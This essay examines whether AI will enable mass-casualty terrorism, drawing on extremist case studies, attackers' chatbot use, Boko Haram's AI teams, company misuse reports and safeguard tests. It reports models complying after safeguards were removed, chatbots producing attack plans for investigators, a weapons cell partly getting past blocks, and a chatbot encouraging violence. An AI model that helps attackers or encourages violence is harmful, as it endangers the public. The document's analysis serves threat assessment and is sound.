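An attacker with a cause often wants a high death toll. In October 2017 a man drove a truck down a cycle path in Manhattan, killing eight people. According to court records, he chose Halloween because he expected the streets to be busier, which followed Islamic State's advice on raising the number of deaths. He took his aim and method from Islamic State and wanted its approval. An attacker like him might use an unconventional weapon if the movement recommended one, but movements with supporters have reasons not to recommend a contagious disease.

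Some attackers want to kill many people, but only members of a group they hate. The gunman who attacked a shop in El Paso in 2019 told investigators that he had wanted to shoot as many Mexicans as possible, and the man who attacked a Pittsburgh synagogue in 2018 told police that all Jews needed to die. A contagious disease would be a poor choice for such attackers because it would spread to their own people, unless biology ever allowed them to select victims by ancestry, as Amodei fears. A poison released inside a place of worship wouldn't spread in this way, so for these attackers, help with chemical weapons may be a more realistic danger than help with pathogens.

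A disease that kills indiscriminately suits an ideology that condemns everyone, and the United States now has an official category that seems to closely match such an ideology.

### Nihilistic violent extremism

In the spring of 2025, federal law enforcement began using the term "nihilistic violent extremism" in court documents. The FBI's director, Kash Patel (2026), told Congress that the term covers violence or threats by people who want society to collapse and whose political, social or religious goals stem mainly from "a hatred of society at large". He ranked nihilistic extremists alongside anarchists as the greatest domestic extremist threat.

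The number of investigations has risen quickly. An August 2025 briefing by the research centre NCITE (2025) put it at more than 250. In November 2026 the FBI's deputy director told a House committee that the bureau had more than 1,474 pending cases, about 85% more than at the start of the year, as the news agency IANS (2026) reported. That would mean there were about 800 cases in January 2026, three times as many as five months earlier, though the FBI may have changed what it counts.

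Many of the investigations concern online networks such as 764, whose members befriend children and then blackmail them into harming themselves or producing sexual images, so the figure of 1,474 is not a count of people planning mass murder.

Counts of actual violence better show what such people attempt. The research lab PERIL tracks cases worldwide, and its *Beyond Sadistic Exploitation* (2026) lists 210 plots and attacks between 2014 and 16 November 2026. There were 8 in 2023 and 69 in the first ten and a half months of 2026. Attackers carried out 108 of the 210 and killed 228 people, or about two per attack. Schools were the target in 146 cases. The median age of the perpetrators was 18 in the United States and 16 elsewhere, and most had praised or copied an earlier killer.

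The people in this category mostly resemble school shooters. They talk about destroying society but usually attack a building they know, with weapons they can get. One reason may be that they are teenagers with few means, in which case uplift could matter a great deal. Another may be that they enjoy watching bodily violence, and they would see very little of it in an epidemic they had started. PERIL's *True Crime and Gore Networks in NVE Incidents* (2026) found links to communities that share footage of real deaths and injuries in 120 of 214 incidents, and links to fans of mass killers in 47. Only 21 incidents had both, but they accounted for 28% of the deaths.

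Analysts disagree about whether "nihilistic violent extremism" is a coherent category. Clifford (2026), in *‘Nihilistic Violent Extremism’ Isn’t a Thing*, calls it a contradiction in terms, because a nihilist believes in nothing and an extremist by definition pursues a goal. He thinks the FBI has lumped together different kinds of people because they use the same online spaces. Members of 764 mostly want sexual gratification and status among their peers, while groups such as No Lives Matter are neo-Nazis who want society to collapse so that white supremacists can rebuild it. After the shooting at the Islamic Center of San Diego in May 2026, news outlets called the attackers nihilistic extremists, although their 75-page manifesto mentioned nihilism only once, as something to fight.

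In Just Security's *Setting the Record Straight on Nihilistic Violence*, analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, argue that nihilistic violence is real and deadly. They linked it to at least eight incidents of mass violence in the United States in 2024, which killed twice as many people as ideological extremists did. But they reserve the term for attackers with no political aim. They apply it to a 16-year-old in Finland who stabbed girls at his school in 2025, because he wrote that he wanted to do something "significant" and "exciting". They exclude a Wisconsin teenager accused of murdering his parents and plotting to assassinate President Trump, because he hoped to start a revolution to save the white race.

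The stricter definition also excludes the man who bombed the Palm Springs fertility clinic in 2025. He believed that life is suffering and that preventing births was a moral duty, and he despised nihilists. These beliefs gave him a better reason to want universal death than almost anyone in PERIL's tracker has, so anyone using the category to find people with a world-ending motive would miss a strong candidate.

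PERIL's *How the NVE Tracker Defines NVE* allows for some ideology, as long as the attacker doesn't mainly expect violence to improve society. That is probably the most workable definition for counting attacks. But Clifford's objection is largely right when the question is who would use greater capability. "Hatred of society" can mean wanting to be admired in a chat group, wanting a white ethnostate or wanting everyone dead, and only someone who wants everyone dead would have much use for a pandemic. The figures show that a growing number of very young people, with no constituency to restrain them, find mass killing attractive, but not how many of them would kill millions.

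### Two skilled exceptions

Bruce Ivins and Ted Kaczynski come up in almost every discussion of what a highly trained loner might do. Together they killed eight people, if the case against Ivins is sound.

Ivins was a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines for the US Army. The FBI concluded that he alone posted the anthrax letters of 2001, which made 22 people ill and killed five of them. Investigators believed that his vaccine programme was in trouble and that he hoped a scare would revive it. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a panel of the National Academy of Sciences later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't prove where the spores came from.

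The letters fit that theory. Some told the reader to take penicillin and others said they contained anthrax, and either warning would be strange if the aim was to kill. None of the five people who died was the addressee of a known letter, and two were postal workers. If Ivins was responsible, he had access to one of the most dangerous materials in the world and used it mainly to frighten people. He killed strangers because the anthrax spread further than he presumably expected, so even an attacker with a limited aim can cause deaths he didn't plan.

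Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, posted or planted 16 bombs between 1978 and 1995, killing three people and injuring 23. In his private journals, he wrote of revenge. In his manifesto, he called for the collapse of industrial society and accepted that many people would die as a result. He aimed most of his bombs at particular people or at universities, but in 1979 he put one on an airliner with dozens of people on board. It produced smoke but did not bring down the aircraft. In 1995 he wrote that he had hoped to kill businesspeople, and that he was now glad the attempt had failed because innocent passengers might have died.

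Kaczynski is the better example for the capability view. He worked alone for 17 years, killed from a distance without having to watch, and wanted an outcome that a severe epidemic might have caused. So Joy's remark that the world was lucky Kaczynski studied mathematics is reasonable. But Kaczynski's regret about the airliner, if sincere, suggests that he would have hesitated to use a weapon that killed indiscriminately.

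### Pilots who crashed on purpose

Airline pilots already have the means to kill a hundred or more strangers every working day, while nearly all the other people in these studies had to acquire them. Investigators have attributed at least six airline crashes since 1982 to a pilot's deliberate actions, though three of those findings are still disputed.

| Flight | Deaths | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Japan Air Lines 350, 1982 | 24 | The captain was severely mentally ill; he survived |
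| Royal Air Maroc 630, 1994 | 44 | Deliberate, though a pilots' union rejected this |
| SilkAir 185, 1997 | 104 | Deliberate according to US investigators; Indonesia's reached no conclusion |
| EgyptAir 990, 1999 | 217 | US investigators blamed a co-pilot's control inputs; Egypt blamed a mechanical fault |
| LAM Mozambique 470, 2013 | 33 | Deliberate |
| Germanwings 9525, 2015 | 150 | Deliberate |

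Together these crashes killed 572 people, including five of the six pilots. Pilots have also been suspected in a few other cases, such as Malaysia Airlines 370 in 2014 and China Eastern 5735 in 2022, but there is no agreed finding.

The world had roughly 300,000 airline pilots in the late 2010s and far fewer in the 1980s. If the average was 200,000 from 1982 to 2025, six crashes in those 44 years is about one per 1.5 million pilot-years, or one pilot in 49,000 over a 30-year career. That is very roughly 20 times Bostrom's one in a million. People who will kill a planeload of strangers when they can do it in a few minutes are rare, but not vanishingly rare. If the same annual rate applied to 100 million people with equally easy means, there would be about 68 such acts a year.

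However, there is no good evidence that any of the six wanted as many deaths as possible. Their planes came down in the sea, a river, a game reserve and the mountains. None appears to have steered for a city or a crowd, although the September 11 hijackers did so with much less training. The passengers' deaths seem mostly to have been incidental to the pilot's own. The Germanwings co-pilot, for example, had hidden a depressive illness from his employer and searched online for ways to kill himself.

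Most pilots who kill themselves don't kill anyone else. If pilots kill themselves at a rate of 5 per 100,000 a year (an assumed figure, well below the rate for men in many countries), about 440 would have done so over the same period, and the six would be little more than 1% of them. In 1999, a grounded Air Botswana pilot who had a quarrel with his employer took an empty aircraft and flew it into two of the airline's other planes, killing only himself.

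The comparison has serious limits in both directions. Airlines screen pilots for mental illness, though imperfectly, and a second person in the cockpit can often intervene, so the rate among unscreened people acting alone could be higher. But crashing an aircraft takes minutes and brings certain death, which suits a suicidal person in a way that months of laboratory work wouldn't. No pilot in the data aimed to kill as many people as possible, but zero cases in 8.8 million pilot-years rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about one in 98,000 per career. Even if one pilot in a million wanted mass death for its own sake, we would still expect to have seen none.

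## What terrorists and attackers have done with AI so far

There are far more AI users than airline pilots. By spring 2026 ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million users and received over 2.5 billion queries a day. Even a rare motive should turn up among so many people. If many of them want mass death and lack only the means, some should have tried to get unconventional weapons with AI's help. If hardly anyone does, violent users should mostly have asked about guns, knives and ordinary bombs.

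### Individuals and small cells

The magazine Mother Jones described four attacks whose perpetrators had used ChatGPT: the Las Vegas vehicle explosion, the shootings at Florida State University and Tumbler Ridge, and a school stabbing in Finland. Tech Against Terrorism found that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT before a deadly explosion in New Delhi, according to *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026). Federal investigators said that the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs had used an AI chat program.

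| Attack | Motive | Use of AI | What AI added | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Wish to die; wanted to give the country a "wake-up call" | Questions about explosives and avoiding surveillance | Probably little, since he was a trained soldier | The attacker died; seven people had minor injuries |
| Florida State University, April 2025 | Unclear; the accused had suicidal thoughts | Questions about crowds, his gun and what happens to school shooters | Quick answers to simple questions | Two killed, six injured |
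| Palm Springs, May 2025 | Belief that life is suffering and should end | Research on explosives | Unclear | The attacker died; four people injured |
| Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | Wish to do something "significant" | Hundreds of queries over nearly four months | Possibly help with planning | Three girls wounded |
| New Delhi, November 2025 | Jihadist ideology | Research on bomb-making | Unknown | More than a dozen killed |
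| Tumbler Ridge, February 2026 | Unclear | Scenarios involving gun violence | Unknown | Eight killed, and the attacker |

None of these attackers is known to have asked for help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The Palm Springs bomber is the most informative case, because he is the only one whose beliefs would have made a deadly epidemic attractive. He set off his bomb outside the clinic on a Saturday, when it had no patients. He may have thought an epidemic was beyond him, or he may simply have wanted to destroy the clinic, since he objected above all to people being born without their consent and a clinic that creates embryos is an obvious symbol of that. Prosecutors also said that another man who shared his views had sent him a large quantity of material for the bomb, which a chatbot couldn't have done.

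The Florida case complicates the argument that simple weapons are available to anyone who wants to use them. In chat logs obtained by a local television station, the suspect asked a basic question about operating his shotgun about three minutes before the shooting began. ChatGPT told him little that he couldn't have found in any manual. But he had arrived to commit a mass shooting without knowing how to use his weapon, so at least some of the low death tolls that look like restraint may be due to this kind of incompetence.

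The Finnish case bears on Amodei's concession that disturbed individuals may lack the patience to make a biological weapon. A 16-year-old kept returning to his plan for almost four months, longer than most people would expect, with questions about tactics, hiding evidence and earlier mass killings. But he used a knife, and typing questions is much less tedious than laboratory work.

After the Las Vegas explosion, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had provided only information already available on the internet, along with warnings. That defence is more persuasive for this attacker, who had a soldier's training, than it would be for a novice, because much of a novice's uplift would come from having public information selected, explained and put in order. The New Delhi cell wasn't made up of novices either. Indian police said that several of its members were doctors, so they had some knowledge of biology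 but chose explosives.

Chatbots may also affect how attackers feel about their plans. A threat assessment specialist told Mother Jones that in about half a dozen recent cases he had seen, getting technical information made insecure people feel powerful. In a few cases a chatbot seems to have encouraged the violence itself, as with the man who broke into Windsor Castle in 2021.

### What OpenAI saw before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

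In June 2025 OpenAI's automated review system flagged a ChatGPT user who had written extensively about scenarios involving gun violence. Employees debated whether to tell the police. The company's leaders decided that the account did not meet their threshold for doing so, a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm, and banned it instead. Eight months later the user, by then 18, killed two relatives at home and six people at a secondary school in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, and then killed herself. OpenAI discovered only after the attack that she had used a second account.

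OpenAI gave two reasons for caution about calling the police: users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause. Michael German, a former FBI agent, agreed that such monitoring produces many false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would carry out a serious attack within a year. A system that flagged 90 of them, and wrongly flagged only one in 100,000 other users, would produce about 8,000 false alarms, so only about one in 90 flagged users would be a real attacker.

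Those odds would be a poor basis for arresting anyone, but police worldwide could look at 8,000 cases a year. The Tumbler Ridge account had also passed the stage where most false alarms are ruled out, because people had read it and found it worrying enough to argue about.

The requirement that a threat be imminent was probably the larger problem, because it excludes anyone still months away from an attack, however serious they are. It would work even worse for biological weapons, since someone two months into a six-month project poses no imminent risk. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. In February 2026 it told the Canadian government that a user may pose a risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack, and that it would now report the same account to the police.

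It is hard to know whether a report would have prevented the shooting. Police already knew the attacker. They had gone to her home after she started a fire, and had once taken guns from the house and later returned them, but she used different guns in the shooting. She had also been hospitalized involuntarily. OpenAI has not released the June 2025 conversations, so outsiders can't judge whether she had decided to attack anyone by then.

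Companies also can't see everything their models are used for. More than nine million people use ChatGPT through business plans, and OpenAI rarely examines their conversations. Most of the half-dozen cases the threat specialist described involved a risk of violence at corporate workplaces. A banned user may switch to another chatbot, and nobody monitors the models people run on their own computers.

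### Boko Haram

The best evidence about an organisation's use of AI comes from *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026). Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist movement, in summer 2025 and early 2026. The movement's insurgency has killed roughly 43,000 people. Former members of both its main factions, which are rivals, described using AI before, during and after operations.

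HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* gives the fullest summary of the findings, which Juelich published in July 2026. Fighters used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models to identify captured equipment, repair weapons, improve explosives, plan attacks and work out afterwards what had gone wrong. Foreign jihadists linked to Islamic State came to the camps between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders, and about 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that the factions also set up AI teams of five to 20 people.

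These teams answered questions for the rest of the organisation, since ordinary fighters generally had no access. An insurgency needs only a few people with internet access who can pass answers along, so poor connectivity in countries such as Chad may limit terrorists' use of AI less than analysts have suggested. Boko Haram's commanders could also ask an AI whenever they didn't understand something, which avoided Aum's problem of having no outsider it could safely consult.

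The former members believed that AI had made them more effective. One said that the group had once sent 200 fighters on an attack and lost 60, and had learned from AI that it sometimes made sense to send only 20. Others described more powerful bombs. Juelich does not measure how much AI improved the group's capability, or claim that any attack would have been impossible without it. But she argues that modest improvements in recruitment, research and communication can together allow something like a coordinated drone attack on several sites.

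These accounts have the usual weaknesses of testimony from people who have left an armed group. They rely on memory, and a fighter who sees bigger explosions after a training course may credit the AI when the trainer or better materials made the difference. Most of the use they describe dates from 2024, and AI companies say their safeguards have improved a good deal since then. But 27 people from two rival factions gave broadly similar accounts, including details about staff, subscriptions and rules of access that would be odd to make up.

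The findings are evidence against the claim that most terrorist groups adopt new technology slowly. They also give warnings about AI a basis in demonstrated use, which critics had said was missing. But the kind of violence they describe fits CSIS's forecast that AI's effect would be cumulative. Boko Haram was already killing people on a huge scale with guns and bombs, and it used AI to do so more efficiently and with fewer losses of its own.

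Some of the former members were open to using mass-casualty weapons. Their attitude should be taken seriously because their organisation had money, territory and experience of extracting answers from AI models. However, it was an attitude rather than a plan, and nobody in the organisation seems to have decided to pursue such a weapon.

These skills are likely to spread. Juelich thinks that training similar to Boko Haram's has probably reached other Islamic State affiliates. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which examines wars other than those between great powers, also expects armed groups to gain AI capabilities through both old and new channels. It concludes that more such wars would probably increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, but stresses that this is uncertain, particularly for biological attacks.

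### Weapons engineers and working scientists

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes six cases of work on conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in northern Yemen. Anthropic chose them because they were notable or new, so they are not a sample of typical misuse.

The Yemeni case comes closest to terrorism. Anthropic describes the users only as a cell based in northern Yemen, most of which the Houthi movement controls. The cell used Claude in place of human software engineers while working on a guided rocket and longer-range missiles, one with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests, but not all. The cell test-fired a rocket, apparently unsuccessfully, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why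 it had failed. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon.

The Russian cases involved a small freelance team and a buyer of military and civilian goods. The freelancers were building a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. They tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real hardware. They claimed funding from the Russian Ministry of Defence and other state bodies, but Anthropic couldn't verify this. The buyer used Claude to find suppliers and draft paperwork to evade European trade controls.

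In China, one user worked on a defence against torpedoes and another on intelligence about microwave weapons. A third worked on software for planning the suppression of air defences, with targets in Taiwan as the default scenario. The motives in all these cases seem to have been war, national service or money. In the four cases that involved designing weapons, the users already had relevant expertise and access to equipment, so AI sped up their work and saved them labour.

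Anthropic also describes five biological cases, all involving working scientists. Their research covered viruses, venoms and toxins, and could have led to medicines and vaccines or to more dangerous agents. Two of the projects aimed at or planned changes that would make viruses more dangerous. Anthropic does not claim any of the scientists meant harm. It withholds their names and countries, partly because identifying them could expose them to harm.

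Claude's contribution varied widely. In the bird flu case, Anthropic judged that it was mostly clerical because safeguards had limited the researcher to the company's weakest models. In another case, a newer model drafted a complete grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour. Anthropic concludes that the cases are evidence of state-linked research with possible military uses, and does not take them as a sign that a biological attack is imminent.

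The users in the weapons and biology cases were engineers and scientists, often backed by an institution, rather than the novices many companies' policies describe. This is closer to what Bergen fears than to Amodei's disturbed loner. But novices may be missing from the record partly because the safeguards were designed to stop them.

Anthropic also observes in the report that users who openly announce a harmful aim are often unsophisticated, while more careful users can make a dangerous project look like ordinary science. Some users may not know what their work is for. Most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet biological weapons programme believed they were doing basic or defensive research. So a company that looks for violent language may notice someone like the Tumbler Ridge attacker but miss a capable team.

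AI has done more in computer crime than in any other field to let one person do the work of many. Anthropic found a lone activist and several individual criminals running campaigns against many victims at once. Each campaign would have needed several skilled operators a year earlier. In one theft from a software company's customers, AI agents did nearly all the work. Kallenborn and Ackerman worried that technology might one day make an individual as dangerous as an organisation, and this has begun to happen in computer crime. The criminals used their new capability to steal data and demand ransoms. Computer attacks are an easy case, however, because an AI model can carry out the whole attack without anyone having to obtain materials or build anything.

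### Counting the plots

The broadest review of cases is *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published on 28 October 2026 by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague. Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI, and analysed twelve violent plots in which chatbots had played a part. They excluded propaganda, which is much more common. Their most recent example is a teenager arrested in Montreal in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack.

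Eleven plots in 22 months is one every two months. That is few compared with the 69 nihilistic plots and attacks in PERIL's worldwide count for 2026. Eleven is probably an undercount, because it depends on police finding a suspect's conversations and making them public.

Drawing on a separate database of cases from 2025, Small Wars Journal (2025) reports that attackers and plotters used AI to learn about subjects such as explosives and secrecy, to refine their tactics, and to picture what they were planning, sometimes by generating images of the attack. These images don't make attackers more capable, though they may strengthen their resolve. The German broadcaster DW quotes analysts at the publication Militant Wire who saw a notable rise in incidents involving AI during 2025.

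We should expect more attackers to use AI even if it makes no difference to terrorism, because everyone is using it more. If 60% of teenagers regularly consulted a chatbot (an invented figure), about 60% of teenage attackers would leave a record of it, just as nearly all of them now leave a record of internet searches. To show that AI contributed, researchers would need to compare plotters who used it with similar plotters who didn't, to see whether the first group attacked more often, killed more people or chose different weapons. Nobody seems to have made this comparison yet.

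### Predictions about a first major attack

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Stephen Casper, Juelich and colleagues published in October 2026, examines how such an attack might happen. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack that AI makes possible.

Casper explained part of the reasoning to Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, an interview for the Harvard Gazette. A major event is one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, thresholds that resemble those in some AI laws. He thought two things were fairly easy to predict:

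- The attack would involve biology, chemistry or computer systems, which are the dangers that AI companies and government institutes mainly test for.
- The attacker would use either a poorly safeguarded model that a company runs itself, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter.

The first expectation rests on what AI experts worry about, which is not good evidence of what terrorists want. Every case in the table above involved explosives, guns or knives, and attacks with familiar weapons can also pass the threshold, as the lorry attack in Nice did with 86 deaths. The first major attack that AI helps with could therefore be a bombing, which the predictions don't cover. Breaking Defense argues that conventional attacks should get about the same importance as CBRN ones, and that AI companies should hire experts on terrorism. Judging by the record so far, equal importance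 seems right for the number of attacks, though perhaps not for the worst that a single attack could do.

The definition also covers a cyberattack that causes $1 billion in damage without hurting anyone. Such an attack would confirm that AI had made terrorists more capable, but it would not show how many people want to kill thousands.

Casper's second expectation has better support. In October 2026 Tech Against Terrorism published results from a test of more than 130 models. Some prompts began by stating plainly that the user was a terrorist who intended mass harm. Three in five models failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. A model failed if it gave even one complete answer about a mass-casualty subject.

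*Güvenlik önlemleri kaldırılan 5 yapay zeka modelinden 3'ü terörle ilgili testleri geçemedi*, an account of the same test by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, reports that the failures came after the models' safeguards had been removed, and that the original versions had refused. One of Meta's models scored 97 out of 100 in its original form and about 3 once altered. The result is therefore mainly a warning about downloadable models, and doesn't show that most chatbots will help a self-declared terrorist.

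### Mass destruction or familiar violence?

Almost everyone in these cases wanted help with familiar kinds of violence or with weapons that armies already use. The motive view predicts this. So does the matching view, since AI suits a bomb-maker or an insurgent commander better than someone who would have to build a laboratory. Boko Haram is the hardest case for the capability view to explain, because it had trained staff, several AI models and years of practice, and used them to improve its ambushes.

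However, the evidence is much weaker than it looks because the sample is tiny. If none of the six attacks in the table involved a request for an unconventional weapon, the share of such attackers who would make that request could still be as high as about 39%, at 95% confidence. The capability view requires only a tiny fraction of attackers to do so, and the people it concerns may not have attacked anyone yet.

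Safeguards make the record even harder to interpret. If 1,000 people had asked a leading chatbot for help starting an epidemic and it had refused them all, most would have given up and a few might have switched to another weapon. The public record would then look just as it does now, and it would look the same if nobody had asked.

The safeguards are far from complete, so the absence of known cases is somewhat informative. In July, *Yapay zekâ modellerine terör güvenliği testi* (Demirel, 2026) reported that the 27 models Tech Against Terrorism had tested gave usable answers to about a third of terrorism-related requests. According to Juelich, the US Government Accountability Office reported in November that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked, including mass-casualty bombings and strikes on the electricity grid.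 Someone planning a conventional massacre could evidently have got help. But companies guard biology more strictly than most subjects, so the rarity of biological cases may partly reflect better protection.

The former Boko Haram members were mostly describing models from 2024, and none of the misuse in Anthropic's report involved the company's most capable models, apart from one case of copying a model's abilities. People who dismissed a goal as hopeless in 2024 may see it as more practical in 2027.

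AI companies hold better evidence about would-be attackers than anyone outside has seen. They know roughly how many users have asked for help with mass-casualty weapons, how many kept trying after a refusal, and how many had also written about wanting to kill. These counts would need careful interpretation, since novelists, students, safety testers and bored teenagers ask alarming questions too. The most useful figure would be the number of users who persisted for weeks, because making a biological weapon would take persistence that people asking out of idle curiosity lack. Even a rough, anonymous count of those users from several companies would be a better guide to how many people want mass death than any list of completed attacks.

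## Whether new means create new motives

The capability, motive and matching views all mostly assume the number of willing people is fixed and focus on what a new tool would let them do. But if some people come to want mass death because it looks possible, even an exact count of dangerous users made before the tool arrived would be too low afterward.

### The warnings al-Qaeda noticed

The clearest sign that new means can create new motives is a message Ayman al-Zawahiri sent on 15 April 1999 to Mohammed Atef, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. A Wall Street Journal reporter later found it on a computer he had bought in Kabul. Al-Zawahiri had been reading a Western book on germ weapons. Pita and Gunaratna (2009) quote him in *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* as saying that al-Qaeda "only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them" by constantly worrying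 in public about how simple they were to make. Al-Qaeda's programme began the next month, on a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

Pita and Gunaratna think al-Zawahiri may have had William Cohen in mind. In November 1997 Cohen, then US Secretary of Defense, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. A photograph of Cohen with the bag was allegedly found in Afghanistan. George Tenet instead said that Aum's 1995 attack had aroused al-Qaeda's interest. Both explanations could be true, since Aum was a large part of why American officials were worried.

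The warnings seem to have changed intent but not motive, by directing an existing wish to kill Americans towards a particular weapon. Al-Qaeda had set up a subcommittee on weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s, several years before al-Zawahiri wrote the message. He was also attracted by a false belief, because the weapon proved far harder to make than he had read. People respond to how feasible an attack looks, so a run of headlines about AI and plague could influence them well before any model makes such an attack feasible.

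Public warnings can interest attackers in a weapon, mostly by claiming that it is easy to make. Someone can explain that an epidemic would be terrible and that laboratories need better security without adding that any graduate could start one. Overstating the ease might waste an attacker's time, as it arguably did with al-Qaeda, but nobody should count on that if the work is getting easier.

The case for warning anyway is strong. Legislators won't make DNA suppliers screen their orders, or AI companies test their models, unless someone publicly gives them a reason. Al-Zawahiri might soon have found out even without public warnings, since he had Aum's example and published books to learn from. And by 2026 the heads of several AI companies had described the danger so often that an attacker would learn very little from one more general warning.

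Whether a warning does net harm depends on how it changes the number of attempts and each attempt's chance of success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning doubles attempts from one a year to two, but prompts precautions that cut each attempt's chance of success from 1% to 0.2%. The expected number of successful attacks then falls from 0.01 a year to 0.004. Without the precautions, it would double to 0.02. A warning is therefore easiest to defend when it comes with precautions that governments or companies can take.

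### Do mass shootings spread?

Some research supports Amodei's remark that mass murderers follow fashions, though the literature is divided. In *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, Towers and colleagues (2015) fitted American data to a model in which each attack temporarily raises the chance of another. They found that each mass killing with guns led to at least 0.30 more such killings on average, and each school shooting to at least 0.22 more, with the effect lasting about 13 days. If the model is taken literally, imitation would account for about 30% of the mass killings and 22% of the school shootings.

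Other studies did not find the effect. Lankford and Tomek (2018), in *Mass Killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013*, re-examined the same years and concluded that the killings were no more clustered than chance would produce. Fox and colleagues (2021), in *The Contagion of Mass Shootings*, modelled shootings and news coverage together. They found that shootings strongly affected the amount of coverage, but coverage had little short-term effect on the number of later shootings.

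The economists Michael Jetter and Jay Walker reached the opposite result in *The Effect of Media Coverage on Mass Shootings* (2018). Natural disasters abroad push shootings off the evening news for reasons unrelated to American gunmen, and Jetter and Walker used this to estimate that coverage on one network, ABC, caused more than half of the shootings in their sample. That is hard to believe, because the sample averaged more than five shootings a week and so must have consisted largely of quarrels and gang disputes, which ABC's coverage probably did not prompt.

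So a burst of imitation within two weeks remains unproven. But a 13-day window is a poor test of the imitation that matters most here, which can come years later. Teenagers still study Columbine more than a quarter of a century after it happened. Tech Policy Press' *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* counts the May 2026 shooting at the Islamic Center of San Diego among the attacks inspired by the massacre at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, seven years earlier. None of these studies can establish whether the copycats would otherwise have killed in some other way or not at all.

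### Vehicles and hijackings

Attackers with different motives have used vehicle ramming. In the 16 months after the Nice attack of July 2016, jihadists drove into crowds in Berlin, London, Stockholm, Barcelona and Manhattan. In the same period, an anti-Muslim attacker drove into people outside a London mosque, and a neo-Nazi did the same in Charlottesville, Virginia. In 2018, a man who wanted notoriety killed 11 people with a van in Toronto. These attackers had little else in common, so they were evidently copying the method rather than following a shared cause.

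The members of the Barcelona cell already meant to kill. They had been preparing bombs and turned to vans after an explosion destroyed their house. Darren Osborne, who attacked the worshippers in London, is more likely to have been drawn into violence by an easy method. Police thought he had become radicalised within about a month, and he then hired a van. He probably wouldn't have spent a year learning to make explosives, though nobody can know what he would have done without the example of earlier attacks.

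Robert Holden's *The Contagiousness of Aircraft Hijacking* (1986) found that successful hijackings in the American wave of 1968 to 1972 led to further attempts, while failed ones did not. Many of those hijackers wanted money or a flight to Cuba, so this is only indirect evidence about killers. Still, it supports Bostrom's point that a first success would inspire others. It also suggests that a quiet period before a first success is little reassurance, since Aum's failures with anthrax would not have encouraged anyone.

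### What happened when an easy method disappeared

Research on suicide comes closest to a natural experiment on whether making an act easier changes how many people commit it. In the early 1960s, the gas piped into British homes contained carbon monoxide and was the most common means of suicide. The industry gradually switched to gas without carbon monoxide for economic reasons. Ronald Clarke, who later helped draw up the MURDEROUS list, and Pat Mayhew described this change in *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (1988).

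Between 1963 and 1975, annual suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 to 3,693, while the numbers rose in most other European countries. Gas accounted for about 2,300 suicides in 1963, more than 40% of the total, and for almost none by 1975. The total fell by about 2,000, almost as much as the number of gas suicides, so few people can have switched to another method.

A smaller case in Israel had a similar result. When the army stopped letting soldiers take their rifles home at weekends, suicides among them fell by about 40%, almost entirely because of fewer deaths at weekends, according to Lubin and colleagues (2010). In both cases the people at risk still had other methods, but a little extra difficulty was apparently enough to get many of them through a temporary crisis.

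This is good evidence against treating intent as fixed, but it applies only partly to killing other people. A suicidal crisis is often short and the person ambivalent, whereas lone-actor terrorists rarely act on impulse. Organisations are even better at finding substitutes. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, found that metal detectors at airports reduced hijackings but that other kinds of hostage-taking increased. The abandoned CBRN plots fall in between. Some plotters switched to a conventional attack, but in up to 20 of the 32 cases the plotters may have given up altogether.

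Evidence on mass shootings is suggestive but thin. Chapman and colleagues (2006) reported that Australia had 13 in the 18 years before it tightened its gun laws in 1996 and none in the following decade. The earlier rate would have produced about seven or eight. But McPhedran and Baker (2011) pointed out that New Zealand had a similar lull without banning the same guns. Both lulls ended. An Australian who had moved to New Zealand killed 51 people at the Christchurch mosques in 2019, and two gunmen killed 15 people at Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025.

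AI would make a method easier instead of removing one. If the effect of removing gas as a suicide method also holds in reverse, a new method as easy as turning on a kitchen gas tap would lead some people to act who otherwise never would have. The airline pilots who crashed on purpose had means almost that easy. But if a biological weapon took six months of work, even with an excellent tutor, nearly everyone whose wish to kill lasts a week would still not finish it. Righetti's risk model assumes that uplift raises intent. The suicide research makes that plausible, but it gives no usable figure for laboratory weapons.

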